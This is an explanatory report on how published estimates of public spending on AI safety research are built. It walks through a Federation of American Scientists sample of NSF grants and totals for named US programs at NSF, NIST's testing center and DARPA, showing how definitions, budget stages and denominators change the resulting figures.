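# Published estimates of public spending on AI safety research, and how their definitions produce their results

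## What an estimate of public AI safety spending has to decide

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Companies, charitable foundations and governments all fund it, governments mostly through research councils, defence agencies, standards bodies and, in some countries, dedicated AI safety institutes. No government publishes an official total of its spending on this research. The available figures come from think tanks, academics, forum authors and data websites. They differ widely, partly because their producers defined "safety" differently and partly because they counted different kinds of money.

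Anyone estimating public AI safety spending has to decide which research counts as safety, which funders count as public, at what stage of the budget process to count the money, how to assign multi-year programs to years, and what total to divide the result by.

### Why every figure is a reconstruction

Governments sort their research budgets by agency, program and broad purpose. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for this, lists 14 objectives, such as health, energy, agriculture and defence, to which countries should assign public research money. Neither AI nor AI safety is on the list. Each project is counted only under its primary objective in international reporting. In the manual's example, a defence ministry pays for fuel cells to power remote military sites, and the money counts as defence spending even though the engineering concerns energy. By the same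 rule, a defence ministry's research on keeping AI systems under human control would be included in the defence total and not listed separately.

The United States publishes figures for AI research in an annual report to Congress on federal computing research. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), divides a proposed $7.8 billion among agencies and 12 subject areas, including AI. Under AI, it describes a focus area called "security and resilience of AI systems", which covers research on making systems interpretable, controllable and steerable, as well as defences against AI-driven cyberattacks. This focus area is about as close as a federal budget document comes to AI safety, but it has no dollar figure. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of academic computing research, has not offered its own overview of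 AI safety funding either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*.

Estimators therefore work from the bottom up, usually by adding up itemized grants, each recorded with a funder, an amount and a date. They search a database for likely grants, then sort them by reading titles and abstracts or by running a classifier, a model that sorts them automatically. Even the total for all AI research has to be built this way. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, an account of an OECD project, reports that no comprehensive method exists for comparing AI research funding across countries and agencies. The team searched 13 funding databases and counted a project as AI-related if its abstract contained one unmistakable term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain. Safety research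 is harder to find by keyword, because "safe" and "robust" are ordinary words in every branch of engineering.

### Which research counts

Under the narrow definition, an estimator counts only work on risks from advanced AI. These include misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend), loss of control (people can no longer correct it or shut it down) and catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concern into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and robustness to distributional shift (reliable behavior on inputs unlike the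 training data).

The broad definition also includes work on robustness, explainability and fairness in any AI system, even a credit-scoring model or a program that reads X-rays. Some estimates add privacy. US and EU officials call roughly this set of topics "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is reliable, secure, explainable, fair and respectful of privacy. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research publications, calls its definition of AI safety research "broad by design".

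Researchers disagree about which of the two concepts is better. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for a very broad one, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm comes from a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept that description if asked, yet often talk and act as though only catastrophes from future systems counted. They consider the distinction arbitrary and think funders would do more good by judging each effort on its merits. That is a reasonable argument about how to run a field, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much public money goes to preventing loss of control, since a broad total could be large even if almost none of it went to that problem.

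The two definitions also share topics, which makes grants hard to sort. Robustness is on the agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and is also a common topic under the broad definition. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, matters both to someone who fears a deceptive superintelligence and to a bank that must explain why it refused a loan. A grant abstract of a few hundred words often leaves the motive for the research unclear.

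The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) started with 2,783 papers, selected 383 as being about AI safety, and sorted those into eight groups by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained work close to the narrow tradition, such as studies of whether an agent will accept correction. The search terms explain part of the imbalance, because they included any word beginning with "robust" and so brought in a lot of ordinary machine learning. But an estimator who searches grant databases with similar terms will find similar projects, and most of the resulting total may then be money that an estimator with a narrow definition would leave out.

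### Whose money, and at what stage

An estimate also needs a rule for what counts as "public". The OECD manual includes central, regional and local government, but lets countries leave out local budgets where the sums are small. It excludes research that state-owned companies pay for out of their own earnings, and tax relief for companies that do research. It also subtracts outside funding. If a government institute has a budget of 10 million and 3 million of that is contract research for outside clients, the public contribution is 7 million. A foundation's share of the cost of a government safety program should be subtracted too, but an estimator working from press releases may not know that the foundation contributed.

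Block grants to universities cause the opposite error. The manual counts the research part of these grants as public research money. A professor who works on AI alignment on a university salary, with no project grant, may therefore be doing publicly funded safety research that does not appear in any grant database.

Then there is the question of what "spending" means. Public money passes through several stages on its way to a laboratory:

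- A **budget request** is what the executive asks the legislature for.
- An **appropriation** is what the legislature votes. In the United States it gives an agency budget authority, the power to commit a stated amount to a purpose.
- An **award** is an agency's decision to give a particular recipient a particular sum. Once the agency is legally bound to pay, US budget documents call the sum an obligation.
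- An **outlay** is the payment itself.

CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, also warns against the common mistake of confusing authorization with appropriation. A law may say that a sum is "authorized to be appropriated" for a discretionary program without providing any of it, so an estimate that adds up the amounts in authorization laws may include money that programs never receive.

The term "commitment" is also confusing because people use it in two ways. In the EU budget, commitments are "legal promises to spend money" on activities that run over several years, according to the Council of the EU's *2026 EU budget*. Payments are the cash that settles promises from the current year or earlier ones, as ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts EU budget for 2026* (2025) explains. The totals for the 2026 budget are close, at €192.8 billion in commitments and €190.1 billion in payments.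 For a single new program they can be far apart, since the EU may promise the full amount in the first year and pay most of it later. In looser use, and in most writing about AI safety funding, a commitment is any sum a government has announced for a program, often covering several years.

Comparing figures from different budget stages can create or exaggerate a trend. The US report to Congress puts federal spending in its AI subject area at $2,237 million for 2024 (final budget authority), $2,357 million for 2025 (based on enacted appropriations) and $1,834 million for 2026 (the President's request). The 2026 figure is 22 percent lower than the 2025 figure. The National Science and Technology Council says this is partly because of a search for savings and partly because requests in high-priority areas tend to be lower than what agencies end up investing. The three figures alone don't show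 how much of the drop is a cut.

### Years, and what to divide by

An estimate of annual spending needs a rule for assigning multi-year programs to particular years. The OECD manual counts the money in the year or years in which the government budgets it, regardless of when the research takes place. A five-year program therefore appears as one large entry if a parliament votes all the money at once, but as five smaller entries if it votes a fifth each year, though the researchers may notice no difference. Differences between national fiscal years have a smaller effect. The US federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so a grant awarded in November 2024 belongs to fiscal 2025.

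An invented example shows how much these rules can change an estimate. Suppose a government announces a £100 million AI safety program and spends the money evenly over five years. One fifth pays for research that meets the narrow definition, and the rest goes to fairness, explainability and general reliability. The same government spends £1 billion a year on AI research of all kinds.

| What the estimator reports | Figure | Divided by £1 billion |
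|---|---|---|
| The full commitment, in the year of the announcement | £100 million | 10% |
| One year's spending, broad definition | £20 million a year | 2% |
| One year's spending, narrow definition | £4 million a year | 0.4% |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, though none contains an arithmetical mistake. The 10 percent in the top row is still a bad number, because it divides five years of safety funding by one year of AI funding. The £20 million in the middle row is ambiguous, because research under the narrow definition comes to the same amount over the program's whole life.

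The shares in the right-hand column depend on the last of the five choices, the total by which the estimator divides the safety figure. Official documents offer several possible denominators. For 2024, the US report lists $2,237 million in its dedicated AI area and another $1,674 million of AI-relevant work that agencies filed under other headings, such as robotics and data management. A hypothetical $100 million of safety research would be 4.5 percent of the first amount, 2.6 percent of the two together, and 0.9 percent of the $11.2 billion for all federal computing research that year.

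Some writers instead publish a capability-to-safety ratio, which is money spent making AI more powerful divided by money spent making it safe. Because the safety figure is the denominator and the smaller of the two amounts, a modest change in the definition of safety can change the ratio a lot. In the invented example, moving from the broad definition to the narrow one multiplies the ratio by at least five.

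### Papers are not money

Grant records are patchy, and many countries release little funding data. Papers are much easier to count, so some estimators measure an output share, which is the percentage of all AI papers in a given collection that are about safety. People then quote that percentage as though it described budgets. The OECD project's account points out that using publications as a stand-in for research funding assumes a direct relationship between funding and output.

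There is little reason to expect AI safety's share of papers to match its share of spending. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of AI papers are about safety and each costs a quarter as much to produce as other AI papers because it needs less computing power, safety's share of spending is 2.7 percent. If each costs four times as much, the share is 31 percent. In general, if safety's share of papers is *p* and a safety paper costs *c* times as much as any other paper, its share of spending is *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*). The two shares are equal only when *c* is 1, and *c* can't be determined by counting papers.

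Even a correct value for *c* would give the share of all funding, not just public funding, since companies, foundations and unpaid authors write papers too. The collections also have gaps. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a review built mainly on peer-reviewed work leaves out much of the field, including many preprints, some research from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and discussions on online forums, where some of the narrow tradition's work takes place. Government safety institutes may spend heavily on testing models or drafting standards but publish few papers. Papers also lag behind grants, so this year's publications partly reflect funding decisions from some years ago.

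Researchers have tried to reconstruct public spending at several scales. The Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of NSF grants, and others have added up named federal safety programs in the United States or looked for safety projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program. Compilers, the people and websites that republish or recombine existing figures, have used some of these numbers well outside their original context. ETO measured safety's share of AI research papers, and a separate count covers conference papers. Stephen McAleese estimated funding for the whole field, which bears on whether governments or philanthropists provide most of it. Campaigners and officials also quote capability-to-safety ratios, which have a separate history.

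## The Federation of American Scientists' estimate for the US National Science Foundation

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization in Washington, published *Trust Issues*, which estimated that roughly 10 to 15 percent of the NSF's AI research money supported trustworthy AI each year. The study covers fiscal years 2018 to 2022, so its latest grants date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No one appears to have repeated the study since, and the figure is best read as historical. *Trust Issues* is still useful because it explains each step, so readers can see how other choices would have changed the result.

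### From 5,000 awards to a sample of 500

The researchers looked only at the NSF's computing directorate (the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering), which is the agency's main funder of AI research. They searched the agency's public award database for nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", "AI", "ML", "NLP" and "RL". The search returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year. Many had little to do with AI, as the researchers had expected, because they preferred a broad search that caught nearly every AI award to a narrower one that missed some.

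The choice of search terms makes a big difference to the number of awards found. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) describes an earlier search of NSF awards for the single phrase "artificial intelligence", which found 1,075 awards active between 1998 and 2017 across the whole agency. The Federation's search, which used nine terms, found about as many in one directorate in a single year. The field's growth explains part of the gap, but many machine learning researchers probably never used the words "artificial intelligence" in their abstracts.

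Next, the researchers gave every award a random number and kept the 100 with the lowest numbers in each year, or 500 in all. They read the title and abstract of each one and decided what the research was mainly for. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI:

- Robustness and safety, meaning reliable behavior in unfamiliar conditions or against inputs designed to fool the system. The study's example is a project on training data that leads a vision model to learn useful patterns instead of spurious ones.
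- Interpretability, such as working out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly.
- Fairness, such as techniques for removing racial or gender bias from a model.
- Privacy, such as an algorithm that lets a model learn a task without using private data.

The researchers labelled the rest of the AI awards "capabilities" if the research makes AI systems better at something, or "applications" if it uses existing AI methods in another field, such as a climate study that runs machine learning on rainfall records. They labelled awards that were not about AI "other" and removed them. Some awards received a second or third category because they seemed to have several aims.

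The denominator included applications, which lowered the share for trustworthy AI. If applications made up 40 percent of AI funds (an invented number), excluding them would raise a 12 percent share to 20 percent. The capabilities category also included general equipment, such as university computing clusters, which can be expensive and which safety researchers may also use.

A broader set of categories could have raised the share. The researchers based their four trustworthy categories mainly on a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. That definition also includes security, accountability and transparency. The study has no separate category for these, so it isn't clear how a project on auditing procedures for algorithms, for example, would have been classified.

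### What the study found

Awards with trustworthy AI as their primary aim received about 10 to 15 percent of the computing directorate's AI funds in a typical year. The Federation found no clear trend in that total. When the researchers also included awards with trustworthy AI as a secondary or tertiary aim, the share over the five years was roughly 18 percent. This method is generous because it counts a grant's full amount even if trustworthiness was a side interest.

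Robustness and safety received about 6 percent of AI funds, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Privacy was the only one of the four categories to change markedly, but the study's summary and findings section give conflicting final figures for it. According to the summary, privacy rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. According to the findings section, it rose from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022, which made it the largest of the four that year.

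Both versions are hard to reconcile with a flat total. Robustness, interpretability and fairness add up to about 10 percent. If those shares had held steady, the growth in privacy would have raised the total from about 10 percent in 2018 to 15 or 16 percent in 2022. Either the other categories shrank as privacy grew, or the yearly figures varied too much for the rise to show. The second explanation is quite plausible because the sample was small.

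### Without privacy and fairness

The 10 to 15 percent estimate reflects a broad definition of AI safety research that includes privacy and fairness. Someone who defines safety as preventing AI systems from failing in dangerous ways might exclude both, which would leave about 8 percent of AI funds (6 percent for robustness and safety and 2 percent for interpretability).

The share under the narrow definition is probably much smaller, but the study doesn't show how small. Its robustness and safety category included research on identifying potential risks and failure modes, so a project on loss of control would presumably be counted together with the vision model that learns spurious patterns. Some interpretability research might also meet the narrow definition. The published shares don't separate any of this work from ordinary machine learning, so they establish only that the narrow share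 was between zero and about 8 percent.

### How much a sample of 100 can show

The researchers chose 100 awards a year because they could sort that many by hand, and they didn't expect a sample two or three times as large to change the proportions much. That may be true of the five-year average, but it is a riskier assumption for single years, because fewer than 100 awards were left in each year's sample after the researchers removed those unrelated to AI.

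The study's text doesn't say how many AI awards were left. Suppose it was 60 in each year. A 12 percent share then corresponds to about seven awards. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of AI awards in the sample. With *p* at 0.12 and *n* at 60, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. The true share that year could easily have been anywhere from 4 to 20 percent. With 40 AI awards the margin would be 10 points, and with 80 it would be 7.

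Other counts of NSF awards don't settle which of these numbers is closest. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports half as many awards for the whole agency as the Federation's search found each year in one directorate. That would suggest that most of the search results were not about AI. But Schoeberl and Dohmen's *Spurring Science* (2023) counted about 8,800 NSF grants for AI research between January 2017 and May 2023, or nearly 1,400 a year, using a commercial database's classifier whose category covers image processing as well as AI.

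Pooling the five years gives 300 AI awards and reduces the margin of error to just under 4 percentage points, so a 12 percent average would mean a true share of roughly 8 to 16 percent. We can reasonably conclude from the study that trustworthy AI, as the Federation defined it, made up a small but not negligible share of the computing directorate's AI awards over this period.

The sample is less reliable for measuring trends. For two years with 60 AI awards each, the margin on the difference between them is about 12 percentage points, as large as the share itself. Trustworthy AI could have grown by half or shrunk by a third without the change reliably showing up in the sample. The study's finding of no clear trend is therefore weak evidence that funding was flat.

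The figures for single categories are even less reliable. Two percent of 60 awards is about one award, so a year's figure for fairness might depend on whether the sample included one particular grant. The rise in privacy research could come from as few as four awards in 2022 and none or one in 2018. If two samples of equal size contained four such awards in total, and each was equally likely to fall in either year, all four would fall in the same year about one time in eight. Privacy research may well have grown, since the study puts the increase around 2020 and the intervening years offer some further evidence, but the first and last years alone don't establish it. The 0.1 percent in the summary is also odd, because in a sample of 60 awards it equals about 6 percent of the average award. It presumably came from a single very small grant.

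These calculations are somewhat optimistic, because the formula applies to shares of awards, while the Federation reports shares of money. A few large grants can make up much of the total. NSF's AI research institutes, for example, each receive up to $20 million over five years. If a sample contained 59 awards of $500,000 each and one $20 million institute, the institute would account for about 40 percent of the money, and the year's result would depend largely on how the researchers classified it.

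Errors in sorting add to this. With 60 awards of equal size, moving three from capabilities to robustness raises the trustworthy share by 5 percentage points. Awards that could fit either category must have been common, since a new training method often makes a model both more accurate and more reliable. The study gives no figure for how often two people sorting the same abstract would agree.

The researchers acknowledged most of these limitations. They called the figures "neither exact nor conclusive" and asked readers to treat them cautiously. They said that many classifications were judgment calls, that none of the research areas has a clear boundary, and that an abstract may leave out aims that appear in the full application. They fairly described the work as an initial look at funding patterns.

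### $20 million or $80 to 120 million

The study also reports that the NSF's dedicated programs for trustworthy AI receive around $20 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million a year that goes to all the agency's AI research. The programs it names are an AI institute devoted to trustworthy AI, Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The study's higher estimate of 10 to 15 percent would be $80 to 120 million a year, four to six times what the dedicated programs receive.

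Most of the gap arises because the two figures count different things. The $20 million covers programs whose stated purpose is trustworthiness. Sorting individual grants also captures work funded elsewhere, such as a robustness project that won its money in an ordinary machine learning grant competition. A figure like the first is more useful for estimating how much the NSF has deliberately set aside for trustworthy AI, while sorting grants is more useful for estimating how much research on the subject it pays for, whatever the program is called.

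But the study never multiplies 10 to 15 percent by $800 million to get $80 to 120 million. The percentage is for the computing directorate, while the $800 million is for the whole agency. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its budget request for fiscal 2023, breaks down its actual AI funding for fiscal 2021. The computing directorate accounted for $344 million out of about $702 million, or 49 percent. Most of the rest came from the directorates for mathematics and physical sciences, engineering, and technology and innovation, with smaller amounts from biology, education and others.

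Multiplying by the agency's total AI funding assumes that the other directorates spent the same share of their AI money on trustworthy AI as the computing directorate did. The study contains no evidence for this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because a biology or physics directorate probably funds more research that uses AI as a tool, which the Federation would have classed as an application. The agency's spending on trustworthy AI in 2021 would have been $34 to 52 million, or 5 to 7 percent of its AI funding, if the other directorates had funded none, and $70 to 105 million if they had spent the same share as the computing directorate.

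The word "AI" raises a similar problem. According to NSF, its AI budget includes robotics and advanced hardware, neither of which was among the Federation's search terms. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* describes an older award search in which only 146 of 3,074 robotics awards also appeared among the AI awards. Recent robotics abstracts may mention machine learning more often, but the $800 million probably still includes many grants of a kind that the Federation's sample missed.

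The $800 million is also from the wrong period, since the sample ends in fiscal 2022. The study's "nearly $800 million" probably comes from NSF's budget request for fiscal 2024, which the study quotes elsewhere. In that request, NSF (2023) asked for $796.48 million for AI. NSF later planned $635.65 million in AI funding for that year, 20 percent less than it had requested, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2026 request.

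Applying the study's shares to the computing directorate's own budget avoids the first of these problems and uses money from one of the years in the sample:

| What counts as trustworthy AI or safety | Share of AI funds | Computing directorate, 2021 ($344 million) | Whole agency, at $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four categories, even as a secondary aim | 18% | $62 million | $144 million |
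| Any of the four categories, as the primary aim | 10–15% | $34–52 million | $80–120 million |
| Robustness, safety and interpretability | 8% | $28 million | $64 million |
| Robustness and safety only | 6% | $21 million | $48 million |

The amounts in the third column are better supported than those in the fourth, though they have the same sampling error as the shares and may still rest on two slightly different definitions of AI. The $20 million for dedicated programs would be about 40 to 60 percent of a $34 to 52 million total, compared with a quarter at most of $80 to 120 million. This comparison is rough because some of the dedicated programs were new in 2023, but it shows that the agency-wide multiplication can mislead people about how the NSF funds this research as well as how much it spends.

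NSF's own language doesn't help in choosing between these figures. Its fiscal 2024 request says that its AI investments will bring many disciplines together to "advance the frontiers of trustworthy AI". The Federation cites this wording as a sign that trustworthiness had become a higher priority. But taken literally, the wording covers the entire $796.48 million, including work on perception, learning and reasoning that the Federation's researchers would mostly have classified as capabilities.

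### What has happened since

Later publications have covered related topics but have not updated the estimate. Schoeberl and Dohmen analyzed far more grants, over a period that overlaps with the Federation's, but they studied how federal agencies divide AI grants between universities and companies, and they give no share for safety or trustworthy AI. They found that the number of federal AI grants stayed fairly steady from year to year, which suggests that the total used to calculate the Federation's percentages was not changing rapidly.

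The Federation returned to the subject in June 2025 with a policy memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. In it, Kraprayoon (2025) proposed more federal research on understanding unexpected model behavior, protecting AI hardware and model weights, and making AI agents safe. These priorities are closer to the narrow definition than the four categories of 2023 were, and the memo does not mention fairness as a research goal. Kraprayoon suggested that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to this work. The size of that change is hard to judge without a current estimate. If robustness and safety still received about 6 percent, as in 2018 to 2022, it might roughly double the funding or more, but the agenda has changed enough that the old category is a poor baseline.

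The NSF's priorities have changed. Its fiscal 2023 description of AI research listed fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, security and robustness. Its fiscal 2026 request still lists explainability and robustness, along with the interplay of AI and cybersecurity, but not fairness or ethics. The request would also cut the computing directorate's AI funding to $284.54 million, 17 percent below the fiscal 2024 plan, while AI funding for the whole agency would rise slightly. The request has no separate line for trustworthy AI. Anyone who applies the Federation's percentages to a recent budget assumes that the mix of research and the division of money between directorates have not changed since 2022.

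NSF may be able to produce a better figure itself. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*, which includes an inventory updated in December 2025, describes a classifier that the computing directorate developed to sort research proposals into budget areas, with "Trustworthy AI" separate from "AI". Staff trained the model on past proposals that already had these tags, so the directorate must have been labelling at least some proposals this way for years. The inventory lists the tool as not yet in use and gives no totals.

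A count from this tool could cover every proposal instead of 100 awards a year, which would remove the sampling error. Someone would still have to identify which proposals won funding and decide what belongs under the label. The classifier estimates the probability that a proposal belongs to each area, and staff choose the cut-off above which it counts. A lower cut-off would put more of the agency's research under trustworthy AI even if the agency funded the same work.

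## Adding up named US federal safety programs

An estimator can add up the budgets of federal programs whose name or mandate concerns AI safety, which is quicker than sorting thousands of grants. Anyone can check the amounts against agency documents. A US list might start with $20 million for an NSF grant program, $10 million for the government's AI testing center, $45 million for other AI research at NIST, and $10 million for a defence program on attacks that fool AI systems.

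These amounts add up to $85 million, but the government never spent that much on the four items in one year. The amounts come from different years, a foundation paid part of the first one, and the last is a budget request.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning components. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Universities and nonprofit organizations could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make nine awards a year, at most five of the smaller kind and four of the larger. If every winner had received the maximum, a year's awards would have cost $10 million.

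The NSF program funds methods of designing safe systems and evidence that they stay safe in unpredictable conditions. Researchers might monitor a deployed system for strange behavior, or reverse-engineer a model to find problems that ordinary testing misses. One failure that worried NSF was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to misalignment and therefore to the narrow definition of safety. But the program also covers the reliability of ordinary systems in medicine and finance. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, so this is a more deliberate safety program than most.

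A quarter of the money appears to have been private. Open Philanthropy, a US charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, thanks Open Philanthropy for funding "a portion" of the call. The $5 million therefore appears to be part of the $20 million, which leaves $15 million from the government. Counting the full $20 million as federal and Open Philanthropy's grant as philanthropy would count $5 million twice.

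The $20 million was also a plan, which depended on NSF having the funds. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. That is slightly more than NSF had planned for a single year.

Researchers spend the grants more slowly than NSF awards them. At the maximum grant sizes and durations, they would spend about $2.8 million a year from one year's awards, and about $5.7 million a year from both years' awards while all the projects were running. Depending on how spending is counted, the program comes to $20 million in total, $10 million a year for two years, or less than $6 million a year for somewhat longer. The $20 million total is easy to confuse with the Federation of American Scientists' figure of about $20 million *a year*, which covers this program and two others.

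### The testing center and the rest of NIST's AI research

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. It tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws, and develops methods for others to do the same. The usual figures for fiscal 2026 are $10 million for CAISI and $55 million for all AI research at NIST, including CAISI.

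The paragraphs of the law that fund NIST contain neither figure and no amount for AI. President Trump signed the law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's main research account $1.249 billion, about a third of it for earmarked projects.

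The AI figures come from an explanatory statement that Congress issued with the law to direct how agencies divide the money. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress wanted "no less than" $55 million to go to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to work through the Center. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves $45 million for other AI research, which would be higher if the Center received less than $10 million.

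People who repeat the figures tend to drop these qualifications. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the Center. Their letter describes the $10 million simply as "allocated" to the Center. It does not add NIST's budget to other agencies' budgets, so it contains no estimate of total federal spending on safety research.

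*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an article on a grant-advice website, makes a larger error. It first reports that the Center itself received $55 million, its largest allocation ever. A few paragraphs later, it divides the same money into $10 million for the Center and $45 million for other research, and says the $10 million matches the Center's funding in 2024 and 2025. Anyone who used the $55 million figure would overstate the Center's budget more than fivefold.

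NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* supports the smaller figure. It lists $56 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and describes the Center's existing base as $11 million. Both amounts are $1 million higher than the figures in circulation, so the difference is still $45 million.

The same document shows that estimates also depend on which budget stage is counted. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million in new funding for AI but obligated only $38.2 million. For fiscal 2026, it expected to obligate $70 million, $14 million more than its new funding, presumably by using money left over from earlier years. An estimate based on appropriations would show growth of 10 percent between the two years, while one based on obligations would show 83 percent.

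### What NIST may receive in fiscal 2027

The President's request for fiscal 2027 would raise NIST's AI budget to $73 million. The entire $16 million increase would go to the Center, bringing its budget to $27 million. This is the only program increase in the request, which would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million, partly by ending earmarked projects. With the extra money, NIST expects the Center to publish eight testing reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four.

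As of early December 2026, the $27 million for the Center is still only a request, because Congress has not settled the funding. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats puts NIST's research funding in that bill at $725 million excluding community projects, a cut of $119 million. The Senate committee has written its own version. Agencies are operating under a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

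In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the Center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee says Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the authorization to $100 million. The $100 million wouldn't have belonged in a spending total anyway, because it was an authorization.

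### DARPA's program on deceiving AI systems

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program to protect machine learning systems from inputs designed to fool them. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The agency called such attacks an "acute safety challenge".

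GARD paid companies and universities to develop defences. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology under a four-year contract that it described only as "multimillion-dollar" (Intel, 2020). The program produced new algorithms and open-source tools, some of which DARPA gave to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

The $10 million figure is the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested nothing for fiscal 2025 because the program was ending. The program ran for several years, so its total cost was almost certainly higher than $10 million, but a single year's request isn't enough to tell how much higher.

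Adding GARD to the NSF program also requires a broader definition of safety than the one NSF used. NSF's call excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", which is what GARD funded.

### How the total changes

The table applies different rules to the same list. It divides Open Philanthropy's $5 million evenly between the two years of the NSF program and uses the $10 million and $45 million figures for NIST.

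| What the estimator counts | Total |
|---|---|
| All four amounts | $85 million |
| All four, minus Open Philanthropy's money | $80 million |
| Public money only, with one year of the NSF program | $72.5 million |
| Public money only, with one year of the NSF program and without NIST's other AI research | $27.5 million |
| New money for fiscal 2026, including NIST's other AI research | $55 million |
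| New money for fiscal 2026, without NIST's other AI research | $10 million |

Including or excluding the $45 million for NIST's other research changes the total most, because it makes up more than half of the $85 million. Removing the philanthropic money lowers the total by 6 percent, or by 12.5 percent if NIST's other research is already excluded.

The $27.5 million total comes closest to the funding for an actual year. In fiscal 2024, the government's share of the NSF program was $7.5 million, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD, and the AI Safety Institute received $10 million, if Cummings is right about its earlier funding. By fiscal 2026, only the Center had new money, so the total was $10 million.

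The total fell by almost two-thirds, but federal safety research may not have fallen that much. NSF's grantees could still be spending money awarded in 2023 and 2024, and DARPA may have moved similar research into programs with other names. A list of named programs gets shorter as programs expire unless someone keeps looking for their successors.

### What the list misses and what it wrongly includes

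The list's largest omission is probably safety research that agencies fund through general programs. The Federation's grant sample implies that NSF's computing directorate alone spent $34 million to $52 million on trustworthy AI, broadly defined, in 2021. The list contains nothing for NSF that year because the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program did not exist yet.

Defence research is even harder to count. For fiscal 2025 the White House requested $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative to develop "trustworthy technology that operates reliably". The initiative's name doesn't mention safety, and it may also pay for much research that makes military AI more capable. Including it would raise the total from $85 million to $395 million. About 70 percent of DARPA's programs involve AI, machine learning or autonomy, according to officials cited by DefenseScoop. Matt Turek, deputy director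 of the DARPA office responsible for information technology, said this makes the agency's work "really difficult to sum up".

The total excludes classified research. Cummings describes the Center's evaluations as unclassified, so any secret testing by defence or intelligence agencies would be additional spending that outsiders cannot count.

The list also includes work that isn't safety research, though little of it at the Center is administration. Of the 34 new positions in NIST's fiscal 2027 request, five are for managers, analysts and support staff, and one is for a standards specialist. Most of the others are for scientists and engineers, including two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Only about $0.8 million of the $16 million increase would go to grants, so a search of grant databases would miss nearly all of it.

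NIST's request does not show how much of the Center's testing counts as safety research. NIST wants $11 million of the increase for rapid tests of AI systems' performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The narrow definition includes testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but not comparing the performance of Chinese and American models. The request covers both kinds of work without giving separate amounts.

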